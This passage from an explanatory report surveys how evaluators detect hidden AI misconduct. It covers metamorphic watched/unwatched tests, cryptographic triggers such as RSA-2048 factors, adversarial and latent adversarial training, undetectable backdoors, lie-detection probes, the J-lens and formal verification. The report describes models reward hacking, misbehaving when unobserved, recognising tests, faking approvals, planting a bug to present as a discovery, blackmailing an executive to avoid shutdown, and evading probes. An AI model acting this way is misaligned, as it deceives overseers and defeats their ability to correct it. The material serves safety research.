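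The lower figures also have problems. Six models is a small sample, and if nearly all models pass a test, small accidental differences decide the ranking. Tests that share a label may also measure different things. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three factors to explain the results well. One factor mostly reflected how strictly models refused requests, and it was almost unrelated to the factor that included truthfulness. An evaluator who averaged the eight benchmarks could therefore mistake a model that refuses a lot for an honest one.

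Self-preservation is an awkward exception. It was the only one of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours that didn't rise with the general factor, and it didn't fit clearly into any of Hunter and colleagues' three groups. Evaluators would like to infer from a model's ordinary good conduct that it will accept being switched off, but this is one of the least supported inferences.

Models seem to have some stable habits, though a consistent style is weak evidence of consistent honesty. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used Epstein's approach to study the working style of 80 models. Of 318 features, such as how often an agent states a plan, 179 were stable within a type of task, and 118 of those also carried over to other types. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that most of the models it tested kept the same relative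 appetite for risk in three settings.

How often a model cheats can depend heavily on the kind of task. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), each of 17 models attempted 38 tasks and cheated on at least three. The models cheated in 30.5% of runs on tasks that imitated a research project, but in only 2.9% of runs on the other tasks. An evaluator who had used only the other tasks would have underestimated cheating on research projects about tenfold.

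All these correlations compare models with one another, so even a perfect correlation would not show that any model is safe. Every model might misbehave in the new situation, with the best-ranked one misbehaving least. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score in Petrova and Burden's study, but it did noticeably worse at resisting manipulation than at refusing harmful requests.

Asking models what they are like would take much less work than observing their behaviour in many situations, but their answers are unreliable. Zhao and colleagues found almost no relationship between models' answers to personality questionnaires and the matching features of their work. For example, the correlation between self-reported extraversion and an energetic style was 0.07. In people, self-descriptions and matching behaviour correlate at around 0.30.

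### Testing whether the answer changes

Evaluators can also compare a model's behaviour across situations. A model that respects its spending limit should do so whether the bill is for 14,000 dollars or 140,000, whether or not anyone is watching, and however the manager words the request. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it when they can't easily say what the right output is. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists a similar method, comparing a model's behaviour under different incentives, among the main ways to detect strategic deception.

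Suppose the evaluator writes 200 versions of the payment scene, with different suppliers, amounts and deadlines, and runs each one twice. In one run, the model reads that an auditor checks the ledger every evening. In the other, it reads that nobody has checked the ledger for months. Nothing else changes. Instead of looking for split invoices, she records whether any supplier received more than 10,000 dollars without approval. The invented results are:

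| | Kept to the limit when unwatched | Exceeded it when unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept to the limit when watched** | 180 | 16 |
| **Exceeded it when watched** | 2 | 2 |

The model did the same thing in both runs of 182 pairs. If the auditor made no difference, each of the other 18 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 2 would be

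2 × (1 + 18 + 153) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.0013.

She can be fairly confident that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is checking. If she had tested it only with an auditor, she would have seen a 2% failure rate and missed the 9% rate without one.

The test can catch strategies the evaluator hadn't thought of, because she didn't have to know how the model got round the limit. But it would also pass a model that exceeded the limit in every run, watched or not, so she needs ordinary tests as well. If the model recognised both versions as tests, it might behave well in both, and its evaluation awareness would then hide the disposition the test was meant to detect.

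A model can have good reasons to behave differently in different situations. In Anthropic's scenes with fictional employers, models reported wrongdoing to outsiders much less often when the company's leaders weren't involved, which is reasonable because the leaders could then deal with the problem. Hints that the company had something to hide, such as a note that a regulator must not find out, made a measurable difference only for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1. The evaluator has to decide beforehand which changes should matter, and people may disagree about that.

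The results can also show which conditions other probes should vary. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played text games in which they could cheat. Most cheated more as the games got harder, while the description of their opponent made little difference. Evaluators who want to know how a model behaves on difficult work therefore can't rely on easy probes, however much they vary the names and settings.

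### An option that no probe contains

Evaluators can infer from probes that a model will behave well in a situation they haven't imagined only if whatever makes it behave well in the probes still operates there and nothing outweighs it. A model may keep to its spending limit because it respects the limit or because it expects someone to check. Relation tests can help to distinguish these explanations, but they can't show whether the model has kept to the limit only because it hasn't seen an option worth exceeding it for.

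Suppose a model breaks a rule whenever doing so would gain it more than 20 points, on an invented scale where paying a bill on time is worth 5. The evaluators vary the setting, the wording and the observer, but the largest gain they think to offer is 12 points. The model passes all 10,000 probes. They can fairly conclude that it follows the rule when it can gain at most 12 points. But a model that would never break the rule, whatever the gain, would produce the same results, because the two behave differently only when the gain exceeds 20 points.

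Both models have perfectly stable dispositions, but the evaluators have measured them accurately over only part of their range and can't see the rest. This is different from the problem Hartshorne and May raised, since they thought conduct depends on the situation.

Defenders of probing can reply that most bad dispositions probably aren't confined to a few situations. The models trained on insecure code revealed theirs in conversations unrelated to code. If a model's disregard for limits shows up in even 1% of varied situations, the chance that it stays hidden in 1,000 independent probes is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000. Evaluators would then have a good chance of discovering the disposition without imagining the worst thing it could lead to. This is a strong argument for broad probing, and it applies to many of the flaws that training is likely to produce by accident.

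Testing behaviour in many situations is much less effective at detecting a disposition that appears only in response to a narrow trigger or a large incentive. Behaviour alone can't rule out such a disposition, which is one reason researchers also look for signs of a trait inside the model.

Evaluators can at least check how well the inference works in situations they know. They could leave out a category, such as everything involving medical records, predict the model's behaviour there from the other probes, and then run the omitted tests. If the predictions were poor, evaluators would have little reason to trust the method in a situation nobody had imagined. Good predictions would justify more trust, but mainly for situations that offer the model the same kinds of options as those tested.

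## Situations that can be described but not built

An evaluator may never test the situation that triggers a model's misconduct because she doesn't know what it is, but even if she knows exactly what it is, she may be unable to test it.

Suppose the finance assistant stays within its limit unless an email contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that the security company RSA made by multiplying two secret primes and then published as a challenge. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly by multiplying them. But nobody knows the factors, so nobody can write that email or include it in a test. Once someone factors the number and publishes the result, anyone could make the assistant exceed its limit by pasting the factors into an email.

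Paul Christiano first gave this example in a 2019 essay on worst-case guarantees. Evan Hubinger credits him with it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post from the same year that develops Christiano's proposed remedy.

In September 2026, the engineer Eric Lu posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, the largest RSA challenge number factored so far. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that finding it may have taken at least seven months, according to another engineer at Lu's company. *New RSA number factored* puts the security of a key that size at 74 bits, compared with 107 for a 2,048-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the work, so factoring RSA-2048 should be about 2³³, or 8.6 billion, times harder and would take about five billion years at the same pace.

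The factors will probably appear much sooner. In 2019, Gidney estimated that a quantum computer would need 20 million qubits to factor a 2048-bit RSA integer. His 2025 paper, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, lowers that estimate to under a million. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* gives a running time of one week. Today's quantum computers are far too small, but a model that waited for the factors might eventually see them.

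### Power that nobody can fake

The prime number example matters because a model might wait for some other signal that is easy to check and hard to fake, even though few people expect it to wait for prime numbers.

| What the model waits for | Can evaluators produce it? |
|---|---|
| An email dated 2030 | Yes, by typing the date |
| The factors of RSA-2048 | No, though they know that the factors exist |
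| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics | No, and nobody knows whether a proof exists |
| A blockchain as long as the one that will exist in 2030 | Only by doing years of computation early |
| Real control of the company's money and alarms | Only by handing over control |

Hubinger discusses the first three. The blockchain example comes from *low vs high stakes alignment*, a reader's notes on Christiano's work. A blockchain is a public ledger. Adding to some blockchains takes so much computing that a long chain is evidence that time has passed.

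The last row is the one that worries safety researchers. *Giving AIs safe motivations* uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which successful rogue behaviour is a real option. A model could check whether it is in one by making small changes and seeing whether anyone can reverse them. An evaluator can simulate a company that has lost control of its accounts, but the simulation may fail one of the model's checks. Giving the model real control would make the evidence perfect, but the test could then cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

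The comparison with prime numbers is too pessimistic in one respect, because multiplication gives a definite answer, while evidence of power comes in degrees and models can misread it. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, and another model might mistake a test for reality and reveal itself. Evaluators can also give a model a little real power, such as control of an account holding $500. These tests would catch an impatient or careless model, but not one that waits until it is certain.

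### Searching for descriptions

In adversarial training, an adversary, usually another AI system, searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and developers train the model to behave well on the inputs it finds. The adversary might understand the finance assistant's rule about RSA-2048 perfectly and still find nothing, because it can't factor the number.

Christiano's solution is to let the adversary submit a description, such as "an email that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Researchers call this relaxed adversarial training, because it relaxes the adversary's task. In Hubinger's version, each round has four steps:

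1. The adversary describes a kind of situation in which the model is likely to act unacceptably.
2. An overseer estimates how likely it is that a situation in real use will fit the description.
3. The overseer estimates how likely the model is to act unacceptably if it does.
4. The developers multiply the two estimates and train the model to make the result smaller.

If α is the description and x is a situation in real use, the penalty is

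P(α fits x) × P(the model acts unacceptably on x, given that α fits x).

Suppose the overseer expects one email in a million to contain the factors, and is 99% sure that the model would exceed its limit on seeing them. The penalty is then about one in a million. "An email about an overdue bill" might fit one email in ten, but if the model would misbehave on only one in a billion of those, the penalty is one in ten billion. The adversary would therefore submit the description with the factors, and the developers could train the model to drop its rule without anyone having seen the factors.

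Honest mistakes, such as misreading an invoice, don't count as unacceptable. Christiano has in mind a clearer boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behavior, and he hopes that staying within it "wouldn't make a hard problem too much harder".

The adversary also needs limits. Otherwise it could submit "situations that would make the model want to kill everyone", and every model would fail by definition. Christiano would forbid such descriptions. Hubinger's first probability makes that ban less necessary, since a description that almost never fits a real situation adds almost nothing to the penalty.

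Descriptions are useful to evaluators because they can be very broad. "Any situation in which the model could take the money and nobody could stop it" includes strategies that nobody has conceived of. To build a scenario test, evaluators would have to supply one such strategy, but an overseer that understood why the model respects its limit might be able to judge the whole class at once.

#### When a low penalty means something

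The method is sound only if the overseer's estimates are reliable. If the overseer estimates that the chance of unacceptable behaviour in real use is below some level ε, the true chance must also be below ε. Hubinger adds that for every dangerous model there must be a description that would convince the overseer of the danger, and the adversary must be able to find that description.

Hubinger considers the hardest condition to be that developers must find a model that is safe and can be shown to be safe. An overseer that can't tell how a model works ought to remain uncertain about it, so even a harmless model would receive a high penalty. He concludes that the approach is unlikely to work unless someone finds a way to make models transparent enough. The approach replaces the problem of building the situation with the problem of understanding the model, which may be easier but is also unsolved.

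A person alone wouldn't understand the model well enough to oversee it. Hubinger imagines a person who can consult the model itself, but this is risky if the model is already deceptive, so he suggests consulting an earlier version that the developers have reason to trust. This works only if they check often enough that the model never gets far ahead of the version that oversees it.

Training against the overseer's judgement can also backfire. *low vs high stakes alignment* quotes Christiano's warning that repeated selection might remove the failures people can understand and leave the rest. He advises developers whose confidence is shaky to treat a potential catastrophe they find as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the problem away and carrying on.

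Experiments in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) support this concern. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared. Adversarial training taught some of these models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving in the tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

### Changing what happens inside the model

A programmer who found the rule about RSA-2048 in software wouldn't need the factors to test it. She could change the program to act as if the check had succeeded. Latent adversarial training applies a similar idea to neural networks.

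A network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one set of numbers, called activations, into another. Suppose h(x) stands for the activations at a middle layer when the input is x, and g stands for the rest of the network. Ordinary adversarial training looks for a damaging change to x. Latent adversarial training looks for a small change δ to the activations that makes

g(h(x) + δ)

as bad as possible. The developers then adjust the network so that it behaves well despite the change. If some activation in the finance assistant means "the factors are here", the search may find a way to switch it on during an ordinary invoice, and training can then weaken the connection between that signal and the misconduct.

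For this to work, the change must come after the layer where the model checks the factors, because an earlier change would have to supply the factors. It must also be large enough. If the signal is normally 0 and the model breaks its rule when it exceeds 5, a search limited to changes of 3 will find nothing. Raising the limit to 6 would expose the rule, but larger changes also produce internal states that no real input could cause, and developers may waste training on those states or damage useful abilities. The model might also spread the signal over so many activations that no small change can switch it on.

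Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the method on image classification, text classification and text generation. They measured how well it handled trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, and types of attack left out of training. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the latent version usually made models both more robust and better at normal inputs. Evaluators want a method that doesn't need examples of the trojans' triggers, and this one didn't. But these triggers were much simpler than a cryptographic puzzle.

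A later version aims the changes at a specific kind of harmful behaviour. In 2024, several of the researchers who later built AuditBench reported that it removed planted backdoors even when the developers didn't know the trigger. The developers still had to say what behaviour they wanted to remove, so the method would help with a model that splits invoices under unknown conditions, but not with a strategy that nobody would think to name.

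*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examined how latent adversarial training affects a model's refusal of harmful requests. Earlier research had shown that an attacker with access to a model's internals can suppress refusals by removing a pattern from its activations. In Llama 2 7B, a small open model, latent adversarial training concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in two such patterns, which accounted for about 75% of the variation. The model then better resisted attacks that used patterns from other models but became more vulnerable to attacks that used its own. Robustness to one kind of unseen attack therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to another, even when both work on the same part of the model.

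### Estimating a chance without an example

Relaxed adversarial training needs an overseer that can estimate the probability of behaviour nobody has seen. Jones and colleagues' forecasts start from actual queries, so they can't provide that estimate for a query nobody can write.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to use a model's internals to estimate how often it would choose a particular word or word fragment as its next output, given various kinds of random input. They work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies such problems mathematically. They used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with only one, two or four layers. They measured the true rates with about four billion samples and found that they ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

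Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. With that budget, plain sampling has about an even chance of seeing the most common of these outputs once, and about a one in 15,000 chance of seeing the rarest. Wu and Hilton compared it with two alternatives:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the output more likely, tests those more often, and corrects for having done so.
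- Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a statistical distribution to its activations, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the output.

Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. This is discouraging for the RSA-2048 problem, because importance sampling has to find actual inputs that cause the behaviour. Activation extrapolation doesn't need such inputs, so it is closer to what an overseer would need, but it was less accurate even on these tiny models.

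In principle, someone could estimate the probability of a behavior without having an example of it. A cryptographic hash turns an input into a string of bits that looks random. Suppose a model misbehaves when the hash of its input begins with 100 zeros. Nobody could find such an input in practice, but anyone who understood the rule could say that a random input has about a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of triggering the misbehavior.

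The factors of RSA-2048 have almost no chance of turning up in random text, but future emails won't be random. Once someone publishes the factors, they could be in thousands of messages a day. An overseer would have to forecast events in the world as well as the model's response to them.

### Backdoors that an inspector cannot find

All these methods assume that a careful enough inspection of the model would reveal something. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that this can be false. They consider a dishonest contractor who trains a model for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the contractor can slightly change any input to flip the model's decision, for example from refusing a loan to approving it.

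They give two kinds of construction, which protect the backdoor from different inspectors.

| What the inspector can do | Models covered | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model inputs and see its outputs | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Read every weight and all the training data | Models built on random Fourier features | A problem called continuous learning with errors is hard |

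The signature version works much like the RSA-2048 example. The contractor adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in the input. A signature is easy to verify but infeasible to produce without the key, so an inspector can't find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. She might still notice the check if she could read the model's code.

Even that wouldn't help with the other construction. A model with random Fourier features passes its input through many randomly chosen waves and learns how much weight to give each one. The contractor draws the waves from a distribution that has a hidden pattern but looks random to anyone without the key. If the assumption holds, no efficient method can distinguish the finished model from one trained honestly. The researchers also give a version for networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

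Modern language models are in neither of these classes, so the proof doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor in one from an inspector who can read all its weights. A weaker result does cover transformers: in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic checks into them. An inspector with full access might notice that something is there, but she can't trigger it to find out what it does.

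#### Flaws that nobody planted

A planted backdoor is hard to find because someone used a secret to hide it. Ordinary training has no secret key and no contractor tampering with the random numbers, so Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect undetectable flaws to arise by accident, though it doesn't rule them out.

*low vs high stakes alignment* quotes Christiano's reason for expecting accidental flaws to leave traces. He argues that training improves only the parts of a model that do something during training, so a model that later misbehaves intelligently must use parts that were already active. In some sense, it must already be testing for the conditions under which it would misbehave. An inspector might then find the test even if she could never create those conditions. *low vs high stakes alignment* expresses uncertainty about this argument, which concerns how models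 learn and is not a theorem.

If the assumptions of the impossibility result hold, no efficient inspection method can certify every possible model as free of backdoors. A developer whose safety case must rule out planted backdoors therefore also needs evidence about how the model was made, such as who wrote the training code and where the random numbers came from. Ruling them out is harder if an AI system wrote the code, because that system could have planted a backdoor itself.

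Developers can also prepare for when the trigger arrives. Christiano suggests a fast detector that checks a model's actions for catastrophes and can raise a few false alarms. In the finance department, this could be a separate program that holds any payment above 10,000 dollars until it has confirmed the manager's approval. It wouldn't need the factors of RSA-2048, but it would have to recognise the payment as a breach before the money left the account.

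## Measuring internal properties and proving limits on behaviour

Suppose a finance assistant breaks its limit only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. It has that rule during every test, but no test can trigger it. An evaluator could look for the rule itself with a property-level test, which checks a general statement about the system instead of its behaviour in one scenario. She could measure something inside the model, such as whether it represents its own report to the manager as false. Or she could try to prove that no supplier can get more than 10,000 dollars without approval, whatever the model decides.

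### How to train a probe

A probe is a small program that looks for one property in a model's activations. To build a linear probe, the simplest kind, an evaluator takes five steps:

1. She collects conversations and labels each one honest or dishonest.
2. She runs the model on each conversation and records its activations h at one layer and one position in the text.
3. She finds weights w and a constant b that make σ(w·h + b) close to 1 for the dishonest conversations and close to 0 for the honest ones. (σ is the same function as in the propensity formula.)
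4. She sets a threshold, for instance one that only 1% of honest conversations exceed.
5. She tries the probe on kinds of dishonesty that were missing from her examples.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers. If an activation contained only two, with h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe's score would be σ(1.5), or about 0.82.

The labelled examples used to train a probe matter more than the calculation it performs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues assembled 163,016 conversations, which they believe is the largest and most varied collection of its kind. Many end with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a fixed answer of "Yes" or "No". The researchers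 chose falsehoods that a reader could identify from the conversation or from common knowledge, so the labels would be right for any competent model. They also built larger probes that take input from several layers and many words at once.

### A good ranking and a useful alarm

Researchers often report a probe's accuracy as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 50%. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, AI agents had instructions to carry out a hidden task alongside the one their user wanted. The best probe picked out the steps that served the hidden task with an AUROC of 98.7%. The best AI monitor that read the agents' actions, but not their reasoning, reached 97.7% and cost far more to run.

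A probe used as an alarm needs a threshold, and a high AUROC can hide poor detection at that threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified work. The probe caught 56.8% of cases when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of ordinary turns, but only 18.9% when they allowed 1%. Even at the 1% setting, an assistant that took 10,000 honest turns a day would produce about 100 false alarms. The researchers also replayed records of a Gemini model's work through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed GLM's activations instead of Gemini's. The probe may therefore have detected signs that a reader would notice in the records, rather than information inside the Gemini model.

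Small mistakes in setting the threshold can also change the result. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research reported that their probes caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got 73.2%.

### Lies that come from training

In most of these experiments, the model had been told to deceive. Evaluators are more worried about a model that has learned during training to deceive. To study this, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hold a secret and deny knowing it. One type of model believed that its user was a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender.

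A model that repeats a trained denial without believing the opposite isn't lying, so the researchers had to check what it believed. They asked the model to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender, and it chose the feminine "allée". They also kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning mentioned the secret. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

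| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's linear probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| A classifier that uses answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

An AI judge that read the models' reasoning did better, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases where that reasoning revealed the secret. They conclude that lie detectors may be useful alongside other audits but can't yet support a confident claim about what a model believes.

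Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same types of model and one of their own. On five of the eight, the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. It was 81% and 83% on the two models with beliefs about gender, and 63% on a model that underperformed at mathematics. The best AUROC in the earlier study was about 75%, so larger probes and more data seem to have helped.

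The new results still come from fairly easy cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies that a monitor had recognised from the model's reasoning. Simply asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, and measuring how strongly it favoured "No" over "Yes", worked about as well as their probe, so these models were apparently doing little to conceal their lies. Developers who use a probe's score in training may teach a model to hide better. Cundy and Gleave found in 2025 that training with lie detectors can produce either honesty or evasion.

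Another limit is that evaluators who measure a model's internals still have to put it in the right situation, as Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model shows. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on the free plan. The probe caught 94% of the false denials with business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials with free customers. The researchers suggest that the character the model plays for free customers may not "believe" it has the goal. An evaluator who tested only the free version would have found almost nothing, just as the evaluators of Betley's model would have without its trigger.

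### Words the model has not said

A probe tests for a property that somebody has named and labelled. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* introduced a tool that does not need labelled examples of lies. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

The lens estimates which words a model is inclined to say, now or later, even if it never says them. The researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ would affect the final layer at the same point in the text and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts, so that it would reflect the model's general habits and not one conversation. The result is a table of numbers J for that layer. Given activations h, the lens scores every word in the model's vocabulary with

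softmax(W · norm(J · h)),

where W is the model's own method of turning its final layer into word scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words form a short list that a person can read.

The researchers applied the lens to conversations from Anthropic's safety audits, which the company reports in the system cards it publishes with new models. In one case from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the model had a second AI agent approve an action and then treated this as a person's approval. While it wrote the message, "fake" and "fraud" ranked highly. In another, the model couldn't find a software bug, so it planted one and prepared to present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared as it changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before its text mentioned deception.

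An auditor who read these conversations could have caught the misconduct without the lens, which mainly added evidence that the model recognised what it was doing. The lens revealed more in a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but words such as "fictional" appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed the patterns matching such words from the model's activations, the share of runs in which it described the scene as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test, though it still behaved well in 93% of runs.

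The lens also worked on a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to seek high scores from the flawed scoring systems used in its training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared when the model answered ordinary questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" but never in a normal version of the model. This is encouraging because the goal showed up even in situations it didn't affect. But the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know them would have had to pick them out from words like "chat" and "assistant". In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, tools of this kind helped less than the best prompting methods, although the experiments didn't include the J-lens.

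Anthropic's researchers don't claim that the lens would reveal every dangerous plan. It names only concepts that can be expressed as a single token in the model's vocabulary, and some of the lists it produces make no sense to people. A model can also do well-practised tasks without using the representations that the lens reads, so if cheating had become routine for a model, the word "fraud" might never appear in the lens's output.

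### The diamond in the vault

Measurement would be most valuable if it could reveal facts that the evaluators don't know. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the difficulty using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions and chooses a series whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video would also look good if a thief took the diamond and tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the system must have worked out that the camera would stop showing the real room, and in that sense it knows that the diamond is gone.

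The overseers don't need to understand the theft. In the discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra points out that people would understand the statement that the diamond is no longer in the room even if the thief used technology no person could follow. Similarly, the evaluator in the finance test could ask whether the six small payments would cause more money to leave the account than the manager had approved, without needing to know about the fault in the bank's software.

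Developers could train a second part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions about the diamond. They would have to train it on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One, the direct translator, puts the information inside the model into human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video.

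| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief took it | An empty stand | No | No |
| A skilled thief took it and faked the video | A diamond | No | Yes |

Training can include only the first two rows, because people would label the third one wrongly. Including it would reward the human simulator for repeating their mistake. Adding cameras would help against some thieves, but a more capable system could fool the new cameras too.

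Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposed remedy, which is to reward reporters whose answers change with what is really happening. If two worlds look the same on camera but the diamond is missing from one, the human simulator gives the same answers in both, whereas a direct translator can tell them apart. But a reporter could also vary its answers because of some irrelevant difference between the worlds, and people would have no correct answers to check them against.

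*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how a probe can make this kind of mistake. It tested probes meant to find the true answer in a model's activations. When a model always answers truthfully, its answer and the truth are the same, so a probe can learn to detect either one. Probes trained only on cooperative behaviour scored close to zero when the model lied, because they ranked the answers almost exactly backwards. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases scored a perfect 1.000. The model still represented the truth, but the first group of probes had learned to detect something else.

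Hollinsworth and colleagues found some encouraging evidence that a probe trained on lies a reader could spot can also catch lies that can't be detected from the text. In their test, two models gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. The researchers removed the models' reasoning, so nobody could tell the cases apart by reading them, and a probe that only imitated a human reader would have scored them alike. Their probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, so it had picked up something about the model that wasn't in the text.

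A hidden goal is still something people can describe, and in these models people had planted it themselves. In every experiment of this kind so far, the people who checked the answers already knew the fact being tested.

A probe could in principle catch all three grades of strategy. The evaluator can detect an unpredicted or unconceived strategy if the model represents its conduct as dishonest, however the strategy works. She can detect an unrecognisable one by asking about an outcome she understands, provided the reporter is a direct translator. In each case she has to supply the right question and good labelled examples, and the model has to know the answer. Thompson's circuit search had no knowledge for a probe to read. Similarly, if training had rewarded a model for paying bills in a strange order without teaching it why the order worked, a probe would find no hidden knowledge.

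### A proof that covers every payment

A proof can cover situations that nobody has listed and doesn't depend on what the model knows. Suppose the company puts a simple program, a gate, between the assistant and the bank. For each supplier, the gate keeps a running total T of the money sent without approval. It releases an unapproved payment of a dollars only if

T + a ≤ 10,000.

Each request has one of three outcomes. The gate refuses the payment and T stays the same, the manager has approved the payment and it doesn't count towards T, or the gate adds a to T after checking that the new total is at most 10,000. So if T is at most 10,000 before a request, it is also at most 10,000 afterwards. Since T starts at 0, it can never exceed 10,000, however many requests the model makes and in whatever order. If the model splits the 14,000-dollar invoice into two payments of 7,000, the gate will pay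 the first and refuse the second, even if the programmer never thought of splitting.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a general version of this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

| Part | What it is | In the finance test |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world | What the gate, the ledger and the bank do with each request |
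| Specification | A precise statement of which effects are acceptable | No supplier gets more than 10,000 dollars without approval |
| Verifier | A method that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model | The argument from three possibilities |

The specification can fail even if the proof is correct. The model could enter the same supplier under a second name, and the gate would start a new total. A gate that never paid anyone would also satisfy the specification, so the company has to specify the useful work the gate must allow as well as the harm it must prevent. Specifying both is fairly easy for payments but very hard for a rule such as "don't mislead the manager".

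The world model can fail too. As with any safety analysis, a proof that the chance of a breach is at most one in a billion gives little assurance if there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important.

### What Spectre revealed about correct programs

In January 2018, Paul Kocher, Jann Horn and other researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in most modern processors. To save time, these processors predict what a program will do next and start that work before checking the prediction. If the prediction was wrong, they discard the results.

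Suppose a program checks that a requested item is within a list before reading it. An attacker first makes valid requests, which train the processor to predict that the check will pass, and then makes an invalid one. Before the check finishes, the processor reads a secret from beyond the end of the list and uses it to choose which other piece of memory to load. When the check fails, the processor discards this work, but the loaded piece stays in its fast memory, the cache. The attacker then measures which piece of memory loads quickly and works out the secret.

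In the usual mathematical description of a processor, the forbidden read never happened. Someone could have correctly proved that the program never read beyond its list, and the secret would still have leaked. The description left out timing because programmers had treated it as affecting how fast a program ran but not what it computed.

The proofs for the best-known verified software had the same limit. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The core has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the project took about 20 person-years. Their proof explicitly assumed correct hardware, and a later proof that seL4 keeps programs' information separate explicitly excluded leaks through timing. Spectre didn't refute either proof, but a customer who had read only the word "proved" might have expected protection that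 neither offered.

Errors also occur where verified software depends on things that were not verified. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that came with proofs. The bugs came from wrong assumptions about such things as the network, the files and the tools, and none was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

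### The case for proving things anyway

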